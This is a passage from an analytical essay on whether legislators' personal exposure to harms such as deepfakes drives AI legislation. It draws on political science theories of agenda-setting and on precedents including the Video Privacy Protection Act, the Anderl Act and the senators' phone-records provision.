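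The evidence on shareholdings is weaker. *The Private Interests of Public Officials* (Peterson and Grose, 2020) compares House members' financial disclosures with five votes on deregulating or rescuing large companies between 1999 and 2008. It estimates how much more likely members with large holdings in the affected firms were to vote for each bill than members with none.

| Vote | Difference in support |
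|---|---|
| Bank deregulation, 1999 | 1.1 points |
| Deregulation of financial derivatives, 2000 | No clear effect |
| Bank rescue, first vote, 2008 | 5 points |
| Bank rescue, second vote, 2008 | 5 points |
| Car industry rescue, 2008 | 8 points |

Only the car industry result is clearly distinguishable from chance. That estimate is more than three times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), while the estimates for the three bank votes are 1.4 to 1.7 times theirs. Members also choose which shares they own, so one who thinks banks are good for the country may both invest in them and vote to rescue them. Peterson and Grose describe their results as associations.

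They also argue that members have the most room to follow their private interests when party leaders have not demanded loyalty and when a bill is too complex for voters to have firm views.

### A shooting in the district

Gun policy is nearly the opposite case, because the parties are far apart and voters have strong opinions. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2026) studied whether state legislators voted differently on guns after a mass shooting in their district. They defined a mass shooting as an attack in a public place that killed at least four people. They used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to place 14,585 legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive. They compared changes in position among the 90 legislators whose districts had one of 53 shootings with changes among legislators whose districts had none.

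The average effect was close to zero. The data rule out a shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, although a sample of 90 legislators is too small to detect a very small change. School shootings and shootings with many deaths also had no clear effect, and the result was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

One apparent exception is John McKinney, the Republican state senator for Newtown, Connecticut, who helped to pass a strict gun law after a gunman murdered 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School on 14 December 2012. But nearly all of the shift in his score towards gun control seems to have come before the shooting. The score fell from 0.398 in 2011 to −0.972 in 2012 and −0.997 in 2013. Chen and Kappelman also found that shifts as large as McKinney's were just as common among legislators whose districts had no shooting.

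A legislator who suffers a personal loss lives with it whatever voters or party leaders want. After a shooting in the district, a legislator may feel grief and hear from angry voters, but usually neither they nor their family were hurt. The pressure to act comes largely through the next election, and it competes with pressure from the party, donors and organised groups. One California Republican told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had warned that every tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm this.

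In the draft votes, every member of Congress represented families whose sons the army could take, but members with draft-age sons of their own were less likely to support conscription. The most restrictive legislator in the gun study, Arizona Democrat Daniel Hernandez, was an intern for Representative Gabby Giffords in 2011 and was with her when a gunman shot her. But this is a single case, chosen because it is extreme.

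Parties also controlled votes on guns and the draft to different degrees, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the difference is due to personal exposure. Legislators' priorities can also change even when their votes do not. A member who always voted for gun control could respond to a shooting by writing a bill or giving up other work to campaign for one, without changing their voting score.

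This suggests that a harm such as a deepfake scam on constituents may do little to change a legislator's vote on AI if the parties disagree about the remedy, though it might do more if they agree.

### When harm leads to silence

Legislators who suffer a harm may withdraw rather than try to do something about it. For *The Gendered Representational Costs of Violence against Politicians* (2023), Håkansson interviewed 23 women and 23 men in Swedish politics and analysed about 22,000 responses to three rounds of a national survey of elected politicians. Håkansson counted threats and harassment as violence, along with physical attacks.

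About 13% of politicians had avoided speaking about or working on an issue because of violence or worry about it, as had 26% of those who had experienced violence themselves. Women were more likely than men to have avoided an issue, by 12 percentage points in parliament and 3 points in local government. In the interviews, almost half of the women and none of the men said without prompting that they had reduced their public visibility.

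Yet almost none of the politicians reported changing their vote or their policies. One woman said, "I don't change what I stand for", but she spent less time "on the barricades". Violence affected priorities more than positions, and studying only votes would have missed this effect.

These figures rely on politicians' own accounts of why they acted as they did. Some may be reluctant to admit that threats changed their vote, while others may cite violence as the reason they avoided a subject they disliked anyway. About 6% had considered leaving politics because of violence, as had 17% of those who had experienced it. Only 1% said they had left, but a survey of elected politicians will miss many who did.

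Research in Southern California suggests that threats change how some local officials vote. In Talking Points Memo's *Threats And Harassment Push Some Public Officials To Quit*, the lead researcher reports that 6% of the local officials interviewed had changed a vote because of the climate of fear. Among those who answered the survey, 43% said that threats and harassment had made them consider leaving their post. These numbers may be too high for local officials in general, because only a little over a quarter of those who received the survey in the first year responded, and people who have suffered abuse have more reason to answer.

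Swedish politicians avoided talking about migration more often than any other issue, because speaking about it attracted abuse. A politician who stopped talking about migration could still support a tougher law on threats. Action on deepfakes depends on whether victims can campaign against the abuse without making it worse.

Whether politicians targeted by deepfakes lead the effort against them probably depends on the kind of deepfake. Some of the politicians Håkansson interviewed said that colleagues admired them for standing up to political enemies, but sexual abuse brought no such status. One woman, who mentioned a person whose nude pictures had spread, thought this would be harder to talk about than other threats. Several men also said dismissively that politicians who spoke publicly about abuse were seeking attention. A politician can use a fake speech as proof of an opponent's dishonesty,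 but publicising a fake nude image may lead more people to look for it. Victims of sexual deepfakes may therefore be less likely to lead the effort against them, even though they have suffered more.

### Which conditions deepfakes meet

The evidence on jobs, families, investments and violence suggests that personal exposure is more likely to make a legislator act under several conditions, and deepfakes meet some of them.

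| Condition | Political deepfakes | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| The harm reaches the legislator or a close relative | Yes, for those depicted | Yes, for those depicted and their families |
| Party leaders leave members free to act | Mostly | Mostly |
| The issue is specific | Yes | Yes |
| Voters have no firm views | No | No |
| The legislator is defending existing law | Usually not | Usually not |
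| Victims can speak about the harm without shame | Usually | Often not |

An effect of exposure is more likely to show in sponsorship than in votes, because deepfake bills are popular with voters and a legislator can please them by supporting somebody else's bill without doing the work of writing one.

Lawyers in state legislatures supported new rights to sue about as strongly as they resisted limits on existing ones. Burden's finding that personal factors are stronger in defence of the status quo is therefore a weaker reason to doubt their influence on deepfake bills, which usually change the law.

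Even if personal experience has a large effect on sponsorship, it might account for few of the bills. Former insurers sponsored about 2.4 times their proportional share of insurance bills, but other legislators sponsored nearly 94% of them. Suppose a legislature has 100 members, 3 of whom are deepfake victims, and its members introduce 50 deepfake bills. If everyone were equally active, the victims would sponsor 1.5 of the bills. At the insurers' rate they would sponsor 3.6, or about two more, and their colleagues would sponsor the other 46. Victims could have more influence than this if their bills were the ones that passed, or if their experience led colleagues to write their own bills.

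## How a concern reaches the legislative agenda

A legislator who has suffered a harm can introduce a bill about it within weeks, but most bills never get a vote. Whether the bill becomes law depends on many things its sponsor doesn't control, such as the legislature's other business and who opposes the bill. Political scientists have several theories of how a concern spreads from one person to a whole legislature. Some allow for the influence of personal exposure, but they also explain why lawmakers might neglect diffuse harms and future risks even if no politician had ever been the subject of a deepfake.

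### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon concluded that lawmaking involves three streams of activity that run side by side, and that it seldom starts with a problem and moves to a solution. In the problem stream, conditions such as rising fraud compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues describe this mood as elected officials' perception of what the public wants.

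A law becomes likely when somebody joins the three streams. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, because they invest time, money or reputation in promoting a proposal. They need a window of opportunity, a short period when a problem seems pressing and the politics are favourable.

Suppose a faked recording of a state senator spreads in March. A colleague already has a bill copied from a neighbouring state, and both parties are nervous about the November election. The colleague is the policy entrepreneur, and the policy window is open. If the legislature adjourns in April without a hearing, the window may have closed by the next session, because the election will be over and other problems will have come up.

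Kingdon lists "the personal experience of a policy maker", along with disasters and powerful symbols, among the things that can push a problem forward. But Kingdon thought that such pushes rarely put a subject on the agenda by themselves and mostly reinforce a concern people already had. Kingdon also found that elected officials have more influence over which subjects get attention, while staff, academics and other specialists have more influence over which proposals are available. A senator who has been deepfaked might therefore get deepfakes a hearing without deciding what the law says.

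Under the theory, a law can also pass without any exposed policymaker asking for it, if a proposal is ready when the window opens. Proposals on frontier models seem to be ready. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), Democratic state lawmakers share and adapt bill language in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, runs a fellowship in AI safety policy entrepreneurship.

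Kingdon's theory is much easier to apply to the past than to the future, because the clearest sign that a policy window was open is that a law passed. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013), in *Multiple streams analysis*, call the theory "a flexible metaphor". They also point out that attention can shift to a new problem without much change in policy, unless policymakers are both willing and able to solve it.

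### Sudden events and fading interest

Thomas Birkland defined focusing events precisely enough to test the idea. In his 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm is concentrated in one place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will draw attention.

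The faked audio during Labour's 2023 conference fits this definition fairly well. Biased hiring software doesn't, because it rejects applicants one at a time and the public doesn't learn of the harm all at once. Deepfakes would therefore have an advantage in reaching the agenda even if politicians were never the victims.

Birkland's theory and the personal-exposure prediction differ on which deepfakes should lead to laws. If laws follow public attention, a notorious fake of a singer or a schoolgirl should do as much to prompt legislation as one of a senator, and a fake that only the senator and a few aides saw should do little. If personal exposure is the cause, that private fake should still change what the senator does.

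Some focusing events have had large effects. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But many disasters raise attention only briefly. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event usually isn't enough, and that opportunities for policy change arise as experience accumulates, including the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions. They also note that school shootings get onto the agenda but don't often change policy, which is consistent with evidence that mass shootings in legislators' districts had little effect on their votes.

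Future risks can also reach the agenda, because an event can count even if it only reveals a possible harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes long-debated scenarios of AI danger as "considerably less hypothetical" by that summer. But an announcement is less vivid than an oil spill, and most voters probably never heard of this one.

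Risks can also reach the agenda without any single event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, yet it profoundly affected Congress's agenda. When warning statistics build up fast enough, they can put a risk on the agenda much as a disaster does. Rapidly improving scores on tests of dangerous AI abilities might do the same, but only if legislators treat them as a measure of danger.

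Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about how long interest lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Downs described a cycle of five stages:

1. A problem exists, but only specialists and those affected pay attention to it.
2. The public discovers it with alarm and is confident that something can be done.
3. People realise what solving it would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem sits in limbo, with occasional revivals.

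Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem harms a minority much more than the majority. Simonpoli (2023) explains that most people then have no personal experience to keep reminding them of the problem. Many AI harms meet this condition, including sexual deepfakes and wrongful rejection by tenant-screening software.

If AI regulation followed Downs's cycle, a scandal would produce a burst of deepfake bills, followed by a decline as the public lost interest. The personal-exposure prediction is that politicians should keep introducing bills, because they remain targets after public interest fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's theory, found that government organisations were most active on an issue either at the peak of public concern or immediately after it. Even if the burst is brief, laws and agencies created in that period may survive long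 after public interest has gone.

### Limited attention and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones base their theory of policy change on the fact that governments, like people, can concentrate on only a few things at once. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), small communities of specialists, officials and interest groups handle most issues most of the time. This lets thousands of issues move forward in parallel, but policy on each changes slowly, partly because the groups that benefit from it resist change. Occasionally an issue reaches the top of government, where Congress and the president deal with only one or a few big issues at a time. New participants then get involved, each change encourages others, and policy can change a lot in a short time.

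Baumgartner and colleagues use American crime policy in the late 1960s as one example. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime rose together as riots spread through many cities. The researchers say nobody can tell which came first, because each reinforced the others. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

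The severity of a problem does not, on its own, explain well how much attention government gives it. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, compared congressional hearings since the Second World War with the state of the problems the hearings dealt with. Hearings on the economy increased when more people named it as the country's most important problem and when Congress was more liberal. These two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation, and economic conditions such as unemployment had no separate effect. Hearings on crime, by contrast, followed the reported rate of violent crime but not the share of people who named crime as the top problem, which was at its lowest around when hearings peaked.

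This theory predicts long quiet periods in AI law, then a rush of laws out of proportion to its trigger. If lawmakers have given political deepfakes too much weight, the theory also offers a rival explanation, since governments routinely over-react to some problems and may have done so here.

State legislators also take cues from other politicians. *Bottom up top down*, a study of 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that state lawmakers' choice of issues to discuss consistently followed debates among members of Congress and the concerns of people in their own states. Concern about deepfakes could spread this way from one legislature to another without new victims in each.

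### Who organises and who pays

The theories so far explain why legislators notice some harms and miss others. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why they might fail to act even on a harm they know about. Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

Suppose 10 companies sell hiring software, and a proposed rule would cost each of them $4 million but save a million job applicants $60 each. The total benefit of $60 million exceeds the total cost of $40 million, so on these figures the rule should pass. But if a $1 million lobbying campaign would defeat it, a single company could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $3 million ahead. No applicant would gain by funding a campaign of that size to save $60. Even a $5 donation would make little financial sense for an applicant,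 because it would barely change the outcome and the rule would protect them whether or not they donated.

Unlike these applicants, candidates threatened by deepfakes are a small group of a few hundred with a lot to lose, and those in office don't need to lobby anybody. Olson's theory therefore leads to the same prediction about political deepfakes as personal exposure does. But its logic isn't specific to politicians, so film studios or musicians with enough at stake should also get attention.

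James Q. Wilson first turned this kind of reasoning into a four-way table in *Political Organizations* (1973), sorting policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few or spread over many. Three kinds of AI law fit into it roughly as follows.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Client politics: a small group gains and few people object. *Election deepfake law* |
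| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must act for the unorganised. *Anti-discrimination law, frontier model law* | Majoritarian politics: the outcome depends on broad public support |

An election deepfake law mainly benefits candidates and slightly restricts anyone who makes or shares political material. It also benefits voters if it protects them from deception, in which case it belongs partly under majoritarian politics. A version that requires social media companies to remove fakes puts the costs on a few large firms and is more likely to cause conflict.

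Anti-discrimination rules for hiring software help many applicants at the expense of developers and employers. Employers are numerous, but trade associations already represent them. Frontier model laws are a more extreme case, because a handful of companies bear the compliance costs and nobody sees the benefit, which is a catastrophe that doesn't happen. Wilson thought laws like these needed a skilled entrepreneur who could use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

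By this reasoning, election deepfake laws should pass more easily than the other two even if legislators don't think about themselves. But Wilson's table can't separate that explanation from self-interest, because the legislators are themselves the clients of these laws.

Large groups don't always lose, as some early state AI laws show. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI laws in three states, including a 2021 Colorado law on how insurers use AI. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations testified for it, and it passed on a party-line vote. The victory was limited because the law required insurers to test their own systems and report the results but had no enforcement. Jacobson and colleagues looked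 only at bills that became law, so their cases can't show how often organised opponents win.

Sometimes a concentrated interest wants AI regulation. In 2019 Idaho required public access to the documents behind software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill. Bail insurers lose business when courts release more people without bail, which the software could encourage. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias, but its supporters dropped this requirement, and the bill then passed unanimously. The insurers' interest is enough to explain the law, without personal exposure among policymakers or public pressure.

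### Paying now for benefits later

The costs of preventing future risks come before the benefits, a problem that Wilson's table leaves out. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Alan Jacobs asked when governments accept costs now for larger benefits later. He studied pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, where politicians had to choose between raising money early and leaving their successors to pay.

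Jacobs argued that three conditions must all hold. Politicians must feel secure enough about the next election, believe that the future benefit is real and worth the sacrifice, and be able to impose that sacrifice over the objections of organised groups.

Frontier model laws do badly on the first condition because AI companies' allies campaign against politicians who support such laws. Axios reported in March 2026 that groups pushing for lighter regulation were spending record amounts against state candidates who backed tougher rules. Cost to voters, the usual electoral danger, matters less here because safety rules for a few AI companies cost most voters nothing they would notice, whereas higher pension contributions come out of their wages.

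Convincing people of the benefit is also harder than it was for pensions. An actuary can estimate a pension shortfall from people's ages and contributions, but no comparable calculation exists for an AI catastrophe. As for the third condition, a state may have the votes to impose costs on a developer, but the federal government could still preempt its law.

Jacobs's argument therefore predicts that even legislators who care only about the public good will neglect future risks. It also predicts some exceptions that the personal-exposure prediction does not. A politician in a safe seat who trusts the experts may work on catastrophic risk without having been harmed by AI.

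### Stories and expert information

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment to test how much it takes to interest a legislator who hasn't been harmed (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, almost all of those in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy that December.

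Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails only described the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

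Expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28% compared with the control messages, and stories increased it by 34%, according to the abstract of the published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. These increases are relative, so if 10% of legislators had responded to the control messages, 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to stories. Schiff and Schiff treat expert information and stories as equally effective. Ethical messages worked as well as economic ones, regardless of party.

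The result counts against a strong version of the personal-exposure prediction, in which legislators take an interest only in what happens to them, because a short email about a stranger's arrest was enough to get more of them to look. The result supports the idea that information can interest legislators in harms they haven't experienced, and it suggests that vivid individual cases are not much more effective than well-presented facts.

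But clicking on a link takes far less time than passing a bill, which can take years. Legislators might read about Williams and then spend the session on a problem that affects them more directly. None of the messages described an AI harm to a legislator, so the experiment didn't test whether such a message would have worked better. It also took place before ChatGPT, when a message about AI was more of a novelty than it is now.

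### Does one AI bill displace another?

Premise 5 is that work on deepfakes takes effort away from diffuse harms and future risks. The main reason to believe this comes from Jones and Baumgartner, who argue that attention to one problem almost always uses up agenda space, so a warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may not in a busy one. They suspect that the Cold War, Vietnam and urban unrest crowded out the economy in the 1950s and 1960s, when hearings did not closely follow unemployment. In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) describes the "serial shift" a legislature has to make before it can decide, from handling many issues at once, as committees do, to focusing on one at a time.

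In the early stages, one bill is less likely to displace another because different committees handle them. Among the AI bills that Jacobson and colleagues studied, Idaho's went to a judiciary committee and a 2019 Illinois bill on AI in job interviews went to a labour committee. A deepfake bill in an elections committee takes no hearing time from either. Popular bills may also need little time. The Illinois committee approved the interview bill with no witnesses and no debate.

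Bills compete for time in the full chamber, but not necessarily with other bills on the same subject. If 260 bills are waiting for a vote and there is time for 200, adding a deepfake bill to those 200 pushes out whichever one the leaders wanted least. If 13 of the 260 are about AI, and a bill's place in the queue is unrelated to its subject, the chance that the displaced bill is about AI is only 5%. The chance is much higher if leaders think they need to pass one AI bill a year to satisfy voters, or if the same two or three members write all the AI bills and have no time for another.

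A popular bill could help a later, broader one, but passing it could also let legislators feel that they have dealt with the subject. The 2019 Illinois law only required employers to tell applicants that AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, the legislature required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person. A Republican supporter described the new requirement as "dipping our toe in the water". But the broader law met more Republican opposition than the first, and one Democrat had warned that notification alone might give employers cover to use the software.

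In the email experiment, legislators were more likely to respond in states with less experience of AI policy. Those in other states may have been less interested because their legislature had already acted, or they may have already known more about AI.

Counting each state's AI laws can't show whether deepfake laws displace other AI laws. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, found that bills to protect individuals, to safeguard information and to govern AI systems more broadly are all prominent on state agendas. They also found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states lead on AI legislation. These states could easily have more AI laws of every kind, including deepfake laws, even if each deepfake law had displaced another AI law. A fairer test would compare states where a deepfake bill narrowly passed with states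 where one narrowly failed, and count the other AI laws each group enacted over the next few years. Fewer in the first group would suggest displacement, while more would suggest that passing a deepfake law makes other AI laws more likely.

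## Laws passed after officials' own privacy or safety was breached

The closest precedents for the prediction are laws passed after officials lost their privacy or came under attack. Some of these laws protect everybody, while others protect only officials. The public gains very little from its politicians' bad experiences unless those experiences tend to produce laws that protect everybody.

### Robert Bork's video rentals

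In September 1987 the Senate Judiciary Committee was holding hearings on President Reagan's nomination of Robert Bork, a federal appeals judge, to the Supreme Court. Michael Dolan, who wrote for the weekly Washington City Paper, used the same video shop as Bork. In The New Republic's *Borking Around*, Dolan recalls asking the assistant manager for Bork's rental list and getting a photocopy. His City Paper article made fun of Bork's taste in films but contained nothing scandalous. News reports, including the Los Angeles Times's *House OKs Video Privacy Protection Bill*, have often stated that City Paper published the list, but Dolan says nobody ever has.

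According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's 1988 report, *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, the article drew on the titles of 146 films that Bork's family had rented. Senator Alan Simpson raised it at the hearings on 28 September 1987, within a week of its publication. Representative Al McCandless introduced the first bill on 21 October, less than four weeks after the article. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a Senate bill in May 1988. The committee approved it unanimously on 5 October, both chambers had passed it by 19 October, and it became law on 5 November, just over 13 months after the article.

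In the *Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, Congress gave officials the same protection as any other "consumer", meaning anyone who rents, buys or subscribes to something from a video business. A business that knowingly reveals what a customer watched owes that customer at least $2,500 in damages, unless it has the customer's written consent or another reason specified in the Act, such as a warrant.

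Bork was a judge, so the legislators who wrote the law had not suffered this harm themselves. But Dolan says that public officials imagined their own rental records coming out, and Senator Patrick Leahy, one of the sponsors, said that what he or Bork watched was nobody's business. Like the fathers in the draft votes, they may have been trying to avoid a loss they could foresee, although they risked only embarrassment.

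The Video Privacy Protection Act protected all customers, including legislators who rented videos, so its broad coverage doesn't rule out self-interest. At a joint hearing on 3 August 1988, published by the House and Senate Judiciary Committees as *Video and Library Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1989), Leahy asked McCandless whether the bill went beyond protecting public officials. McCandless answered that it covered a cross section of the whole population.

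Congress might well have passed something similar without Bork. The Senate committee listed 11 earlier federal privacy statutes, going back to 1970, including a 1984 act that stopped cable companies from disclosing what their subscribers watched. Leahy and Representative Robert Kastenmeier, who introduced the House companion bill, had worked together on a major privacy law in 1986. Congress probably dealt with video records when it did because of the article, but the sponsors had been interested in privacy long before it appeared.

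The law also met little resistance, partly because its sponsors made the concessions they had to. Video shops tended to support it. Mail-order sellers objected to being covered, and the final law still covers them, but it makes a concession that the original Senate bill did not. Companies may disclose the subject matter of a customer's videos for marketing if the customer has had a clear chance to refuse. The sponsors had also wanted to protect library records, but that section was dropped after the committee could not settle how it would affect law enforcement, so the law protected only video records, the kind that had embarrassed Bork.

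Ordinary customers still rely on the act. On 14 October 2026, the Supreme Court heard arguments in a case brought by Michael Salazar, who accuses Paramount of telling Facebook what he watched on a sports website (Kunzelman 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The lower courts disagree about whom the act protects.

### A law for judges

In July 2020 a gunman shot and killed Daniel Anderl, the son of federal judge Esther Salas, at her New Jersey home. The murder drew attention to how easily an attacker can find a judge's address online. New Jersey's two senators and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina introduced a bill that year to let federal judges remove such information. Congress passed a later version, the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, on 15 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill (Reuters, *Judicial security measure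 clears U.S. Congress as part of defense bill*, 2022). The act covers federal judges, including Supreme Court justices, and their immediate families.

The law passed about 29 months after the murder, more than twice as long as the video act took, even though the harm was far worse. Some of the delay came from senators who wanted to broaden the bill. Rand Paul blocked the 2020 version for this reason, according to CDIA, a trade body for companies that deal in consumer data. A year later, Ted Cruz tried to add current and former members of Congress, and the Judiciary Committee held off, according to Roll Call's *Senators weigh online protections for lawmakers' personal info* (2021). Legislators who felt threatened had a suitable bill before them but did not get themselves covered by it.

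Even the judges may have gained less protection than the law's name suggests. Just before the bill passed, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that it exempted almost all data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information (EPIC, 2022). The group wanted Congress to write a comprehensive privacy law instead. Several states have passed their own versions, called Daniel's Laws. Ciolli (2026), in *Judicial Security in the Data Economy*, defends them against the claim that they violate free speech by restricting true information, but acknowledges that at least one federal court has struck down parts of one.

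### Members of Congress first

On 14 June 2025 a gunman murdered Melissa Hortman, a Democratic member and former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband, and shot and wounded State Senator John Hoffman and his wife. Nine days later, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 2144 in the US Senate. The bill would let members of Congress, their families and their staff have personal information removed from the internet. Cruz had wanted much the same thing in 2021, so the shootings probably created an opportunity to advance his earlier idea.

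On 29 September 2025, Senator Ron Wyden tried twice to extend to more people the protection against data brokers that S. 2144 offered to Congress. The Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript of debates, shows unusually clearly why a law might protect only officials. Wyden said that the Minnesota gunman had repeatedly used data brokers' "people search" websites to find his victims' homes. He asked for unanimous consent to pass S. 2850, which would have given all Americans the same protection. Under this procedure, the Senate can pass a bill immediately unless a senator objects.

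Cruz objected, saying that he agreed with the aim but that the wording could stop parents and police from knowing where convicted sex offenders live. He offered to hold a hearing on broader protection.

Wyden then proposed S. 2851, which covered Congress, state and local officials, and survivors of sexual assault and domestic violence. Cruz objected again for the same reasons, adding that there were at least tens of thousands of state and local officials. He argued that if the bill grew, another senator would object and Congress would end up with nothing. Wyden had said he would not block the narrower bill, and the Senate passed it that night, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Senators Back Bill Hiding Personal Info Despite Censorship Fears* (2025).

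Members of Congress do face more danger than most people. In 2025 the Capitol Police investigated nearly 15,000 threats and other worrying statements or behaviour, according to Panetta's *A state lawmaker was assassinated last year. Who is keeping others safe?* (2026). That is about 28 for each of the 535 members, though the total includes cases about their families, staff and the Capitol itself. A higher risk could justify protecting Congress before the general public, but it is a poor reason to leave out abuse survivors, whose attackers may be looking for them. Cruz's argument was about what could pass, and he did not claim that survivors were safer.

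The narrow bill did not become law quickly either. PolicySoup's *S. 2144 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in mid-2026 as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning the House had received it but had not sent it to a committee. Transparency groups had warned that the bill was too broad and would censor legitimate speech.

### State proposals after the Minnesota shootings

State legislators had more reason than members of Congress to identify with Hortman and Hoffman. Panetta reports that several states considered bills to let lawmakers remove their home addresses from public records, and that 25 states now allow candidates, officially or informally, to spend campaign money on personal security. These measures protect only officials and candidates.

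Ohio's House Bill 457 covers both the killing of elected officials and politically motivated violence against anyone. Republican state representatives Josh Williams and Jack Daniels proposed it in September 2025, and Devin Scarborough analyses it in the University of Cincinnati Law Review. One clause would make the deliberate killing of any elected official aggravated murder, the most serious form of homicide in Ohio, with a sentence of death or life without parole. As worded, this would apply even if the killer's motive was not political. Another clause would do the same for killing anyone because of their political beliefs or affiliation. The bill would also add ten years to the sentence for other violent felonies with a political motive, whoever the victim was.

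The sponsors cited the murders of Hortman and of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist who held no office. The bill appeared about three months after Hortman's murder and only about a week after Kirk's. If fear for their own safety had been the main cause, the murder of a fellow state legislator should have been enough to prompt a bill. Kirk's murder was more prominent, and he was closer to the sponsors politically, so public attention and party loyalty explain the timing at least as well as fear does. His murder also helps to explain why much of the bill covers people outside government.

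Scarborough doubts that the bill would prevent much violence, because longer sentences deter crime less than a high chance of being caught. If so, the bill would give even officials little except a statement that the state takes their safety seriously.

### The senators' phone records

In 2025 eight Republican senators learned that the Justice Department under President Biden had obtained their phone records without telling them, as part of Arctic Frost, an investigation into attempts to overturn the 2020 election. That November the Senate added a provision to the funding bill that ended a government shutdown. The provision let only senators sue over such seizures. According to Cowboy State Daily's *House Passes Bill That Repeals Spying Reparations Provision For Lummis, Others* (2025), they could claim at least $500,000 for each instance, going back to 1 January 2022. Some other outlets gave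 $500,000 as the maximum.

This case looks more like self-interest than any other here. A right to sue may discourage future seizures, but backdating it by almost four years could only pay the senators affected by searches that had already happened. Senate Majority Leader John Thune defended the provision as a protection that members of both chambers would probably want, according to Fox News' *Republicans set to grill Jack Smith on 'politicized' charges against Trump*. His Democratic counterpart, Chuck Schumer, first agreed to it to protect Democrats under President Trump and later supported repeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune attempt to alter controversial 'Arctic Frost' provision blocked*.

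House members, who had been left out, were furious. Speaker Mike Johnson said he had not known of the provision until after the Senate passed it. On 19 November 2025 the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal it (Axios, *House votes to repeal Senate's $500k perk for seized phone records*, 2025). On 22 January 2026 it voted 427 to 0 to attach the repeal to spending bills that Congress had to pass within days (Bloomberg Government, *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe*, 2026).

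The senators whose records the department had taken were angry about it, but they disagreed about the provision. Graham promised to sue for as much as he could get, blocked repeal in the Senate and then held up the January funding deal to save parts of the provision. Most of the others called for repeal or said they would not use their new right to sue. Josh Hawley, who was also affected, told Semafor that the provision was "a bad idea" and that hearings and prosecutions were a better way to hold the department to account. Public criticism of the payments may also have changed some minds, so the senators' statements are not a reliable measure of what they would have supported in private.

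### What decides who gets protection

| Harm | Main response | Whom it would protect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper obtains Bork's video rentals, 1987 | Video Privacy Protection Act | Every customer | Law after 13 months |
| Gunman kills a judge's son, 2020 | Anderl Act | Federal judges and their families | Law after 29 months |
| Justice Department obtains senators' phone records | Right to sue | Senators | Law in November 2025; House voted twice for repeal |
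| Minnesota shootings, June 2025 | S. 2144 | Members of Congress, their families and staff | Passed the Senate only |
| Minnesota shootings and Kirk's murder, 2025 | Ohio House Bill 457 | Officials in one clause, anyone in others | Proposed |

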